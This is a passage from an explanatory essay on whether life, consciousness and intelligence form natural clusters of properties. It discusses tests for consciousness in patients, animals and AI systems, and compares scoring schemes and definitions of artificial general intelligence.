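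This is the best evidence in any of the three studies that living things form a cluster, and the program found it without information about which entities counted as alive. But the boundary is in a strange place. A definition that took the grouping literally would count human red blood cells as alive, even though they have no nucleus and can't reproduce, and would exclude a virus that produces millions of offspring.

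Next, Abbott and Persson tested whether a classifier, a program that gives each criterion a weight and adds up the results, could sort the entities into living and non-living. When they labelled the seven doubtful cases as living, the classifier was right about 14 of the 32 entities, or 44%. That is worse than always guessing "living", which would have scored 75% because 24 of the 32 carried that label.

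They take the poor result as a sign that adding information doesn't necessarily help to separate life from non-life. But the classifier probably had too many overlapping criteria and too few cases to set its weights sensibly. In the same data, having genes had a correlation of 0.83 with the label "living", so a rule using genes alone would have sorted about 30 of the 32 cases correctly. The classifier could have given all its weight to genes, yet it scored only 44%. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a strict definition is possible.

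When Abbott and Persson labelled the doubtful cases as non-living, feeding and homeostasis (keeping internal conditions steady) each sorted all 32 entities perfectly. The apparent strict definition with one condition depends on how they scored the entities. To get a perfect match, they must have given red blood cells a 0 on both criteria. Yet red blood cells take up glucose and use its energy to pump sodium out and potassium in, which keeps their internal salt levels steady. Another biologist could reasonably have given them a 1 on both, and the match would no longer have been perfect. Abbott and Persson call their results preliminary for this sort of reason, and hope that repeated rounds of scoring will lead to agreement.

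Natural selection, which is central to NASA's definition, was among the weakest predictors under either labelling, probably because several of the listed non-living things, such as prions and memes, also spread in varying forms. Abbott and Persson infer that general criteria such as order and adaptation might apply to unfamiliar life but are bad at separating organisms from other things on Earth, while criteria that separate these well, such as having genes, might not apply elsewhere.

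The study's main limitation is that all seventeen organisms are related, which better scoring wouldn't fix. If their common ancestor fed, kept its internal conditions steady and used DNA, its descendants would mostly do so too, and the three properties would occur together in the data whether or not they need each other. Adding a cell built from simple chemicals, without parts from existing organisms, as the thirty-third entity would be more informative than adding any number of animals and plants.

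## Can consciousness be identified by a cluster of signs?

Biologists can point to millions of species that everybody agrees are alive, but researchers who study consciousness agree only that healthy adult humans are conscious when awake. They disagree about newborn babies, people with severe brain damage, fish, insects and computers, and some doubt that people lose all consciousness under an anaesthetic.

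People who ask whether something is conscious are usually asking about phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences. A toothache feels a certain way to the person who has it, whereas presumably nothing feels any way to a thermostat. These examples help convey what the word means, but they don't settle whether a fish has experiences. Modern research began without a definition that could settle such cases. As Dror, Bergerbest and Salti recount in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025), Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990 to compare brains in states that researchers already accepted as conscious or unconscious, and to let the findings gradually refine the concept.

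The usual evidence that people are conscious of something is that they say so. Babies, animals and some people with brain damage can't do this, so we can learn very little from their silence. One response is to replace the concept with others that are easier to measure. In 2017 Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider proposed two: whether information is available throughout the system, and whether the system monitors its own processing. Bayne and Shea, in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, object that this changes the subject unless someone shows that the two replacements account for everything people meant by consciousness. Another response is to accept any measure that correlates well with what people report. But if researchers judge a measure only by its agreement with reports, they can never use it to show that a report was wrong.

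### The natural-kind strategy

Bayne and Shea propose to study consciousness as doctors once studied hepatitis. Doctors used to diagnose hepatitis from jaundice, fever, the patient's history and an examination of the abdomen. They noticed that one variety spread in outbreaks, while another took longer to appear and had no obvious chain of transmission. Researchers later traced these patterns to different viruses. Doctors still use jaundice as a rough sign, but a test for the virus can overrule it. Applied to consciousness, the strategy has five steps:

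1. Start with cases that nearly everyone accepts as conscious or unconscious.
2. Collect as many possible signs of consciousness as you can, of different types.
3. Find out which signs tend to occur together.
4. Look for the property or process that explains why they do.
5. Use that discovery to revise the signs, including the ones you started with.

As a first step, Shea (2012), in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, lists four fairly uncontroversial signs of consciousness: saying what one saw, picking it out on request (by pressing a button, for example), using the information to plan a voluntary action, and consciously remembering it later. A conscious person may not show all of them. People with aphasia, who have lost language through brain damage, may be unable to describe what they see but still show the other three.

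The second step adds signs that nobody would have guessed from the meaning of the word "consciousness". If a puff of air hits the eye while a tone is still sounding, people learn to blink at the tone whether or not they can say that it predicts the puff. If the puff comes shortly after the tone stops, they seem to learn only if they can report the connection. In another test, an experimenter briefly shows the word "frigid" and asks for any other word that begins with "fri". People who consciously saw "frigid" avoid it, while those who saw it only unconsciously tend to give it. Shea's list also includes patterns of brain activity, such as neurons that fire in synchrony about 40 times a second.

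Shea calls a set of signs a nomological cluster if they occur together more often than chance would predict and some of them can be used to predict the rest. This is close to Slater's idea of a stable cluster, but Shea also expects a natural reason for the clustering. Bayne and Shea don't require a single essence behind the signs, and they allow consciousness to be a homeostatic property cluster or a kind unified by shared ancestry, as species are.

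### Aphasia and sleep

Psychologists have used this method before. Brain injuries affect language in many ways, but some patients understand speech well and talk in halting, ungrammatical phrases, while others talk fluently and understand little. Shea describes the first group as having damage around Broca's area, at the front of the left hemisphere, and the second as having damage further back, in Wernicke's area. Psychologists can use these groups to make predictions. If several patients in the first group show little semantic priming (the way that reading "doctor" helps people recognise "nurse"), a new patient with the same pattern of speech probably will too.

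This example is less clear-cut than Shea suggests. Neurologists have since found people with lasting Broca's aphasia whose Broca's area is intact, and many patients don't fit any of the classic types.

Sleep is a better precedent. Researchers recorded sleepers' heart rate, breathing and eye movements, how they responded to sounds, and what they said on waking. These signs fell into clusters, each with its own pattern of electrical activity in the brain. Slow brain waves, for instance, predict a lower heart rate. When patients at sleep clinics say they hardly slept but their recordings show several hours of sleep, doctors generally trust the recordings on that point.

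### Could a new sign overrule what people say?

Research based on people's reports can show that some of those reports are wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that a person's report and a new brain test agree in 960 of 1,000 observations, 480 times that the person was conscious of a picture and 480 times that the person wasn't. They disagree 40 times, 20 in each direction, and the brain test is right in all 1,000 observations. A report of seeing the picture is then correct 480 times out of 500, or 96% of the time, although reports are always wrong when they conflict with the test. Researchers could discover these errors if the other signs, such as learning to blink after the tone, agreed with the brain test in the 40 disputed observations.

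Shea's main concern is whether people have experiences that they can't report or use. Many scientists think the brain has a mechanism, often called a global workspace, that makes information available to speech, planning and memory at once. If all the signs form one cluster and this mechanism explains it, that is good evidence that consciousness and availability always occur together. Research might instead find two clusters. For example, loops of activity within one part of the cortex might produce some of the signs, and the global workspace the others. The loops and the workspace would normally be active together, but occasionally the loops would be active alone.

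Shea rejects the objection that researchers could detect experience only through the mechanism that makes it reportable. If experience is a separate process in the brain, it should have effects of its own, which scans and experiments could pick up. Shea compares this to the comedians Penn and Teller, only one of whom speaks on stage. With your eyes shut, you have only Penn's word that Teller is there, but you could open your eyes or reach out a hand.

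Finding two clusters would not show which one is consciousness. The local loops might be experience itself or an unconscious stage that usually leads to it. Shea suggests that a word like "conscious" refers to whatever makes people's predictions with it succeed, and that the loops would explain some of that success. But the global workspace would explain the rest, so this principle seems to support both candidates.

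### Working outwards from agreed cases

In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024), Bayne, Seth and colleagues set out how the strategy could apply to people and animals who can't report anything. They call any procedure for detecting consciousness a C-test. Its sensitivity is the share of conscious subjects who pass, and its specificity is the share of unconscious subjects who fail. Both depend on who takes the test. Following a spoken command is strong evidence of consciousness in a patient, but not much evidence of it in a computer program.

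Researchers would first compare the tests in adults who can report their experiences, and put more trust in tests that agree with one another. They would then try those tests on a neighbouring group, such as patients with brain injuries or sleeping adults, along with new tests that suit that group. The results would change how far they trust each test, even in the original group, and they would start from these revised estimates with the next group. Bayne and colleagues compare this to the history of the thermometer. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of hot and cold, but now trust a thermometer over that sense.

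Researchers have to decide which groups count as neighbours. Newborn babies are closer to human adults than octopuses are by ancestry, but adult octopuses might be closer by some measures of ability. Peters (2026), in *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts*, proposes measuring proximity along several dimensions and stating it explicitly in a statistical model, where it determines how much a finding about one group should change beliefs about another. Peters also argues that before asking whether a particular animal or machine is conscious, researchers should find out whether any projectible cluster of properties extends across such different systems.

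### A patient who can't answer

A person can show some signs of consciousness while lacking others. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues described a young woman who met all the clinical criteria for the vegetative state, in which patients have periods of wakefulness but show no sign of awareness. When they asked her, in a brain scanner, to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home, her brain activity resembled that of healthy volunteers doing the same. In a later version of the procedure, described in *Distributed harmonic patterns of structure-function dependence orchestrate human consciousness*, patients alternate 30 seconds of imagining with 30 seconds of rest, five times, and hear only a one-word cue at each change.

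The patient followed commands in a brain scan but did not move when asked. Under the natural-kind strategy, researchers look for the explanation that best fits what they know about both tests. Brain damage often destroys the ability to move while leaving other abilities intact, so there is an obvious explanation for her failure to move besides a lack of consciousness. Doctors can therefore count the scan result as a sign of consciousness and give less weight to a lack of movement. *The Clinical Utility of fMRI for Identifying Covert Awareness* cites an estimate that up to 20% of patients who seem entirely vegetative may be aware.

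Failing a brain test for responses to commands is much weaker evidence about consciousness than passing one. In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported that 60 of 241 patients who didn't visibly respond to commands did respond in a scan or a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Among 112 patients who could visibly follow commands, only 43 (38%) responded on these tests.

Suppose a patient passes the tennis test but fails another, in which doctors play a film and check whether the patient's brain follows the story as healthy viewers' brains do. Bayne and colleagues recommend comparing the likely error rates of the two tests. To use invented numbers, suppose 20% of the patients tested are conscious, the tennis test detects 40% of the conscious ones and the film test 50%, and each test wrongly passes 1% of the unconscious ones. The odds of consciousness start at 1 to 4. Passing the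 tennis test multiplies them by 40, and failing the film test roughly halves them, which leaves odds of about 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. If the tennis test wrongly passed 20% of unconscious patients instead, the same results would leave the probability at about 20%, where it started.

The result therefore depends mostly on how often an unconscious brain would pass. Critics have argued that the scan tests volition, the ability to do something deliberately, and not experience. *It is time to combine the two main traditions* answers that willing something is itself an experience, and that patients must understand the command before they can obey it. The paper concedes that the second point doesn't rule out complex processing without experience. An automatic reaction to the word "tennis" is less plausible, because the activity lasts until the cue to rest. In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues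 also had one patient answer yes-or-no questions about his family by imagining tennis for "yes" and his home for "no", and five of six answers were correct. If he had answered by blinking, few people would doubt that he was conscious.

### Scoring systems against theories

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and checked whether existing AI systems had them. The indicators include a global workspace, processing that loops back on itself, and monitoring of the system's own perceptions, each from a different theory. They assumed, as a working hypothesis, that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. They concluded that no system at the time was conscious, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one with the indicators. In their 2025 version, they treat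 each indicator as evidence that raises or lowers the probability of consciousness.

This works like the test in the invented example of five properties, where each property a thing had multiplied the odds of membership by eight. That figure came from knowing how common the property was among members and non-members. Florentin Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, points out that nobody has such figures for machines, because there is no set of AI systems that researchers have independently established to be conscious or not. Suppose someone gives a system a 10% chance of being conscious and thinks an indicator is three times as common in conscious systems. Finding the indicator raises the chance to 25%, but no one can check whether about a quarter of the systems with that score are conscious.

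Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, try to include the disagreement among theories in the calculation. They sort theories by the level of description at which each locates consciousness. The table lists their five levels, with invented probabilities that an AI system has what the theories at each level require.

| Level | What it describes | A theory at this level | Probability (invented) |
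|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What the system does | Behaviourism | 90% |
| Computation | How it processes information | Global workspace theory | 60% |
| Causal structure | How its physical parts affect one another | Integrated information theory | 10% |
| Organism | How a body keeps itself alive | Anil Seth's theory, which ties consciousness to living bodies | 2% |
| Organism and environment | How it engages with its surroundings | Enactivism | 2% |

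The overall probability is an average of the five, weighted by how likely each level is to be the one that matters. The same evidence gives 53% to someone who puts 80% of the weight on computation and 5% on each of the others, but 10% to someone who puts the 80% on the organism. For current language models, Chandaria and colleagues got results from below 1% to roughly 80%, depending on these weights and on how they read the evidence. They present this range to show how much the assumptions matter, not as an estimate.

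Their model tracks 37 indicators and treats evidence at one level as relevant to the others. In a strict version, a system that meets the requirements for consciousness at one level must also meet those at every level above it in the table. A person who is fully conscious but completely paralysed, without even eye movements, is a counterexample, because their brain processes information normally but there is no behaviour to observe. A looser version therefore makes the links between levels probabilistic.

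Chandaria and colleagues say they treat the structure of consciousness as an input, whereas the natural-kind strategy is meant to discover it. The weights in their model must add up to 100%, and evidence about a system doesn't change them. If consciousness turned out not to be a single kind, or to depend on something outside the five levels, the model would still return a number. Research using the natural-kind strategy could reveal either problem, but until it does, the strategy gives little guidance to a company that has to decide how to treat a machine now. Chandaria and colleagues consider the approaches complementary and suggest that the strategy could be used to test their hierarchy.

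### Several kinds, or none

The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2018 that researchers already disagree too much about the signs of consciousness for the natural-kind strategy to start. Different initial signs would lead to different samples, and perhaps to a different number of clusters. Bayne and Shea reply that nearly everyone accepts reports, deliberate action and memory as signs, and that research groups should converge on a real kind wherever they begin, because each group keeps adding signs. This is a good reply if there is only one kind to find, but if there are several, the groups could settle on different ones, just as some hepatitis researchers might have found only virus A and others only virus B. Bayne and Shea accept this and say that the only way to find out is to try the strategy.

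Other philosophers, including Elizabeth Irvine, argue that no natural kind corresponds to "consciousness". If they are right, the strategy would fail, but the failure would be informative, since the signs either wouldn't cluster or would cluster for unrelated reasons.

Finding two or more kinds would be harder to deal with, and fish are an example. They have no cortex, so they can't have the loops between the thalamus and the cortex that some scientists think consciousness requires. But *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* notes that fish could be conscious if local loops of activity were enough. In humans both types of loop normally occur together, so scientists may not be able to tell which matters by studying humans alone. Chin (2015) argues in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness* that borderline creatures,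 which are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not, are a serious problem for scientists who study consciousness as a natural kind and find more than one.

Doctors solved a similar problem with hepatitis by dividing the disease into types, each with its own name and treatment. Biologists could likewise divide the loops in fish into two types and name them, but that wouldn't settle whether a hooked fish is in pain, which people also want to know.

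Bayne and Shea accept that consciousness, like life, may have borderline cases. They add that showing few signs doesn't make a creature a borderline case, since something could hide every sign in a fully conscious person. A creature is a borderline case when the process that produces the signs is only partly at work.

### Is there such a thing as fool's pain?

Another objection is that "conscious" doesn't work like "gold". Fool's gold looks like gold but isn't, whereas Kripke argued that whatever feels like pain is pain. The philosopher Peter Carruthers similarly holds that people who talk about conscious states mean the felt qualities themselves, not whatever natural kind underlies them.

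Bayne and Shea reply that the felt quality could itself be a natural kind. The strategy requires that what people are talking about when they say "conscious" is a natural kind, but they needn't intend the word to name one. It would work even if experience weren't physical, as long as the laws of nature tied it to some physical property. This seems right, because the strategy can correct judgments about other people, animals and machines without implying that people in pain feel nothing.

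### From humans to octopuses

The strategy starts with humans, so researchers may mistake features of human consciousness for features of consciousness in general. Bayne and colleagues themselves say that a theory of consciousness based only on humans might be like a theory of the elements based only on copper. Research on life has the same problem, because life on Earth is the only known example.

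Bayne and Shea compare consciousness to nitrogen. People had only encountered nitrogen as a gas, but chemists who understood its molecules could predict that it would be a liquid at low enough temperatures. Similarly, if researchers found that a particular kind of information processing explained the signs of consciousness in humans, they could work out which signs depend on the human brain and which to expect in any conscious animal. An octopus might process information in the same way with a very different nervous system. *Insect Consciousness* points out that this reasoning assumes that different structures can produce the same mental states. A scientist who thinks consciousness is identical to a particular process in the mammalian brain would reject that assumption.

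Bayne and colleagues are encouraged by measures of the complexity of brain activity, which have tracked consciousness across sleep, anaesthesia, hallucinations and coma. These successes support the idea that consciousness is a single kind, but only in humans. Koch argues that even perfect evidence from babies, animals and patients wouldn't show that an indicator means the same thing in a machine. Drawing that conclusion requires a further assumption about which features of living brains matter.

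Koch suggests testing the assumption piece by piece, with systems that share only some features of brains, such as neurons grown in a dish and connected to a computer, or chips that imitate neurons. If an indicator stopped agreeing with the others as soon as the material changed, researchers would have a reason not to apply it to computers. If the indicators continued to agree, the assumption would have passed a test, but that wouldn't show that any of these systems was conscious.

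### Machines that learned from human text

Language models raise a more specific problem. When people describe a toothache, what they say is normally caused partly by the pain. A language model learns to continue enormous amounts of text by people who have had toothaches, and that is enough to explain why it can describe one. The model may therefore show the sign without its usual cause, much as Kripke's reptile looks like a tiger without being related to one.

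Chandaria and colleagues distinguish a test that can't be applied to a system from one that can be applied but has a rival explanation. A test that can't be applied should leave the odds that the system is conscious unchanged, while a test with a rival explanation should count for less. They put the verbal signs of language models in the second group, because developers build these systems to reproduce human-like signals. To avoid this problem, the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed keeping a system isolated and seeing whether it comes up with ideas about inner experience on its own. Models trained on ordinary human writing have already been trained on such ideas, so their use of them is weak evidence of consciousness.

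Another way is to change something inside the model and check whether its reports change to match. Chandaria and colleagues describe experiments by Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, who inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's processing and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Some models detected the change and named the concept more often than chance, and they rarely reported a change when nothing had been inserted. Copied phrases about inner life can't explain these results, because the correct answer depended on what was happening inside the model at that moment.

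This makes the reports better evidence of self-monitoring, one of the two properties that Dehaene, Lau and Kouider proposed to study in place of consciousness. Whether the reports are also evidence of experience depends on what explains the cluster in humans. Bayne and Shea say that if the explanation is a way of processing information, checking a computer for it would be relatively straightforward. If the explanation is something only living things have, the machine might feel nothing even if its reports are accurate.

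## Is intelligence a cluster, and do AI systems belong to it?

Psychologists have been giving intelligence tests for more than a century. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Later researchers found the same pattern, which psychologists call the positive manifold, in nearly every kind of mental test. For example, people who know many words also tend to be good at puzzles and to remember longer strings of digits, though there are plenty of exceptions.

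Spearman proposed that every test draws partly on one general ability, which he called *g*, and partly on something specific to that test. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with *g*, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. If vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, puzzles 0.7 and digit memory 0.5, vocabulary should correlate with puzzles at 0.56 and with digit memory at 0.40. Real scores roughly fit this pattern, and *g* usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people on a broad set of tests. A single underlying ability would explain the pattern, but other arrangements would produce the same correlations.

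### Three explanations of *g*

Spearman suspected a common cause, a sort of mental energy that some people have more of. Others have since proposed the speed or efficiency of the brain's signals. If somebody found such a cause, it could come to define intelligence, as the bacterium Koch identified came to define consumption, which doctors had recognised by a cluster of signs. Nobody has found one so far. Geneticists have linked hundreds of variants to test scores, but each has a tiny effect.

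In 2006 the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues showed that *g* could appear without any general ability. In their model each ability grows towards its own limit, and the other abilities push it further. A child with a good memory learns words faster, for instance, and a child who knows more words finds it easier to reason. With two abilities, x₁ and x₂, each ends up at its own limit K plus a fraction M of the other:

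x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁

If the two limits are independent and vary by the same amount from child to child, the adult abilities will still correlate at 2M/(1 + M²), which is 0.55 when M is 0.3.

The third explanation goes back to Godfrey Thomson, who pointed out in 1916 that test scores may correlate simply because the tests draw on some of the same mental processes. If two tests each draw equally on 100 small, independent processes and have 50 of them in common, their scores will correlate at 0.5. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a modern version in 2016, in which the shared processes are mainly those that control attention.

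Correlations at a single time can't distinguish between these explanations, just as they can't distinguish a network of symptoms from a hidden common cause. Studies that follow people over time are more useful. In a 2017 study, Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice. Those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary, and those who started with better vocabulary gained more in reasoning, as van der Maas's model predicts. But if abilities strengthen each other much, training one should improve the rest, and reviews of memory training have found little benefit beyond tasks similar to the trained ones.

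Intelligence most clearly counts as a homeostatic property cluster under van der Maas's model, because Boyd explicitly allowed for properties that help cause one another. A common cause would also make it one, at least until someone identified that cause and used it to define intelligence strictly. Thomson's explanation fits least well. Shared processes cause the correlations, but nothing keeps the abilities themselves together, and the cluster would weaken if a psychologist chose tests that shared fewer processes.

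### Differences between people and abilities within a person

*g* describes how people differ. If everybody in a town had the same scores, psychologists couldn't calculate any correlations there, but the townspeople would be no less intelligent. Abilities that are correlated across people can also change in different directions in one person. Between the ages of 25 and 65, most people get slower at timed tasks but keep learning words. Injury can create larger gaps between abilities. Two years after an operation left him unable to remember new events, Henry Molaison scored 112 on an intelligence test, above the average of 100.

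The word "intelligence" can refer to two clusters. One is a pattern in people's test scores, where someone who scores higher than others on one test will probably do so on the next. The other is the set of abilities that nearly every adult has to some degree, such as talking, recognising faces, planning a meal and remembering yesterday. The second matters more when people ask whether a machine has general intelligence, because they want to know what else it can do.

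### Ten abilities

Several companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that is about as capable as a person in every area. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition was stable enough to judge such a claim.

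*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which sorts human abilities by how scores on many tests correlate. It gives ten points to each of ten broad abilities and requires all 100 for AGI.

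| Ability | An example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding a fact in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a list of numbers | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
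| Retrieving long-term memories | Answering without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Mentally rotating a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The list of ten abilities came from studying how people differ, but Hendrycks and colleagues use it to ask which abilities a single system has. This is a reasonable way to get a broad list, as long as nobody takes it as evidence that the abilities depend on one another.

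This definition is strict because it requires a score of 100%, so a system that lacks any part of the list fails. Below 100%, the score works like a weighted count, in which strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Slightly lowering the required score would therefore produce a cluster definition. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, used a lower threshold when he forecast the arrival of AGI. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott 2025), he estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028. Such a model could lose a few points anywhere but could not entirely lack any of the ten abilities.

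The strict version faces the same problem that stripeless tigers posed for definitions of "tiger". A deaf professor would lose most or all of the ten points for hearing, and someone who can't tell which of two notes is higher would lose part of a point. Even if 90% of adults earned full marks on each ability, only about 35% would earn them on all ten if the abilities were independent (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The positive correlations between abilities would raise that share, but not above 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a full score represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every dimension. That is a legitimate standard, but it is well above what people ordinarily mean by general intelligence.

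In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd doubted that the later GPT-5.4 would reach 100%, even with software that improved its memory. He also guessed that 100% wouldn't be enough, because some abilities are hard to test.

### Reynolds's cluster

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues that general intelligence is a homeostatic property cluster, made up of abilities and the mechanisms that keep them together. In people, these mechanisms include memory consolidation and strategies for working around a weakness. He criticizes the ten-ability score for counting every ability equally and for testing a system only once.

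His proposed weights combine each ability's loading on *g* with his own judgment about which abilities the others depend on. His illustrative weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% for working memory, 12% for reading and writing together, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for storing and retrieving memories, and 6% for speed. These weights raise GPT-5's score in the table from 57% to 64% and GPT-4's from 27% to 30%.

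This result is odd, because Reynolds complains that a system unable to retain anything lacks something essential to intelligence, yet under his weights that failure lowers the score by less than before. The problem comes from the loadings, which measure whether people who are better at one thing are better at others. An ability can have a modest loading even if everybody would be badly off without it. Reynolds admits that he relies on correlations because nobody can ethically damage people's memories to see what else fails. Surgeons accidentally did something close to that to Molaison, and Molaison's test score held up.

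Reynolds's second proposal is a set of stability measures, each running from 0 to 1:

1. *Profile stability* compares a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses before and after a change in conditions, such as a delay or the loss of a tool. If the two patterns correlate at r, the measure is (1 + r)/2.
2. *Durable learning* is the share of newly taught material that the system still knows in fresh sessions one, three and seven days later.
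3. *Error decay* is the proportional fall in errors over several attempts at a task, with a penalty if errors rise along the way.

The overall index is the cube root of the product of the three scores. For example, an invented system whose patterns correlate at 0.8 scores 0.9 for profile stability. It answers 80% of questions on new material correctly straight after the lesson, then 40%, 20% and 12% in later sessions. The later results are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.15 of the first, so its durable learning score is their average, 0.30. Its error rate falls steadily from 80% to 20% over five attempts, which gives 0.75. Its index is ∛(0.9 × 0.30 × 0.75) ≈ 0.59, a little below the ordinary average of 0.65.

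If the system retained nothing, the product would be almost zero whatever its other strengths. Memory is therefore practically a necessary condition in the index, even though it has little weight. Reynolds wanted a graded cluster in which mechanisms can partly substitute for one another, but multiplication prevents this when one of them is missing altogether. Profile stability is undefined for a system with equal scores on all ten abilities, because such a system has no pattern of strengths to correlate.

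Reynolds tested none of this on an actual system, but he offers four predictions, with numbers he calls illustrative. One is that, of two systems with similar ability scores, the more stable one will do better in real use within six months. If that is false, he says, stability adds nothing outside the laboratory.

### Taking away the notebook

Reynolds also wants researchers to test systems without outside supports such as search tools and stored text. He takes a moderate drop in performance to mean that the support was extending a real ability, and a drop of more than about 30 percentage points at the first step to mean that it was hiding the lack of one.

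A 2026 result shows how hard it can be to apply a cluster concept of intelligence to AI systems. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when OpenAI's software preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, Astra scored 98.6% at its highest effort setting and used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. When the model could carry forward only notes that it chose to write, it scored 62.7%.

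The 36-point drop would count as a collapse by Reynolds's rule of thumb. But the people who played these games also kept their reasoning from one move to the next, which nobody would call a prop. Whether preserved reasoning belongs to the model or to the equipment around it is an instance of Craver's problem of where a mechanism ends, and the answer determines whether Astra looks superhuman or well short of it. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can as efficiently as a human can, did not claim that Astra had reached it.

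### Penalising uneven profiles

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to taking an average at all, because it lets mathematics compensate for amnesia. He replaces it with a family of means:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/p)

Here the s's are the ten ability scores as percentages. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest scores matter more. At p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, and far below zero it approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 drops from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (He starts from 58% for GPT-5, a point more than the total in the table.)

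The measure exposes unevenness, but the 24% figure depends on an arbitrary choice. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with one-millionth of the human level. If he had used one-hundredth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% instead of 16%, and its overall score about 36%. No memory test could distinguish one-millionth of the human level from one-hundredth. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on an earlier ARC test, which were 10 to 18%, but the two scales are unrelated, so the match is poor evidence for the lower score.

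People with one severe deficit also do badly on this measure. A deaf adult who scored zero for hearing and full marks for everything else would average 90% but have a coherence score of about 38%, even though losing one sense doesn't leave a person with 38% of a general intelligence. Some weaknesses limit all the other abilities and some don't, and a formula that treats all ten abilities alike can't distinguish them. To do that, researchers need to know how the abilities depend on one another, which is the part of the cluster theory that no one has yet worked out for machines.

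### Comparing the definitions

Huang and ARC Prize were not the only ones to disagree about Astra. The consultancy Forrester, in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, counted it as a first stage of AGI on its own criteria of learning, collaboration and tool-building. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, had by then proposed a way to compare such definitions. He judges each by whether it could settle a public claim that AGI has arrived, and uses five criteria:

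- whether competent people could agree on the result of a test
- whether it fixes in advance how broad the abilities must be
- whether it states if the system must act on its own
- whether it names the people or standard for comparison
- whether results stay comparable over time

| Type of definition | Testable | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
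| Does most paid work better (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of performance and generality (Google DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matches an educated adult's abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learns new skills efficiently (ARC Prize) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

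He adds a separate audit of who wrote the definition, who profits from a positive verdict, who certifies it and who may change it. Such an audit is clearly needed when a chipmaker's chief executive announces that AGI has arrived without defining the term.

Aguilera Briones then applied the definitions to the common argument that AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Only the first type of definition could support this conclusion. The comparison with an educated adult comes from a type of definition that requires parity across the whole range of abilities, but the argument leaves out that requirement. This analysis is useful, but he assigned all the marks himself, and nobody else has checked whether they would assign the same ones.

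Aguilera Briones's criteria also leave out Carnap's test of fruitfulness, which is whether a definition leads to general laws. He instead counts a definition as fruitful if it gives comparable verdicts over time. A definition could do that and still, like a postcode, support almost no other inferences about the thing it applies to. To find out whether "generally intelligent" supports predictions about machines, researchers have to examine whether machines that have some abilities tend to have others.

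### One factor in the benchmarks

Researchers have repeated Spearman's analysis using AI models instead of schoolchildren, and benchmarks (the standard tests for AI) instead of school subjects. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models: comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac then analysed 591 models on twelve tests. According to *One Capability or Many?* (2026), they found that the tests had an average correlation of 0.73 with one another. They also found a single general factor, which correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

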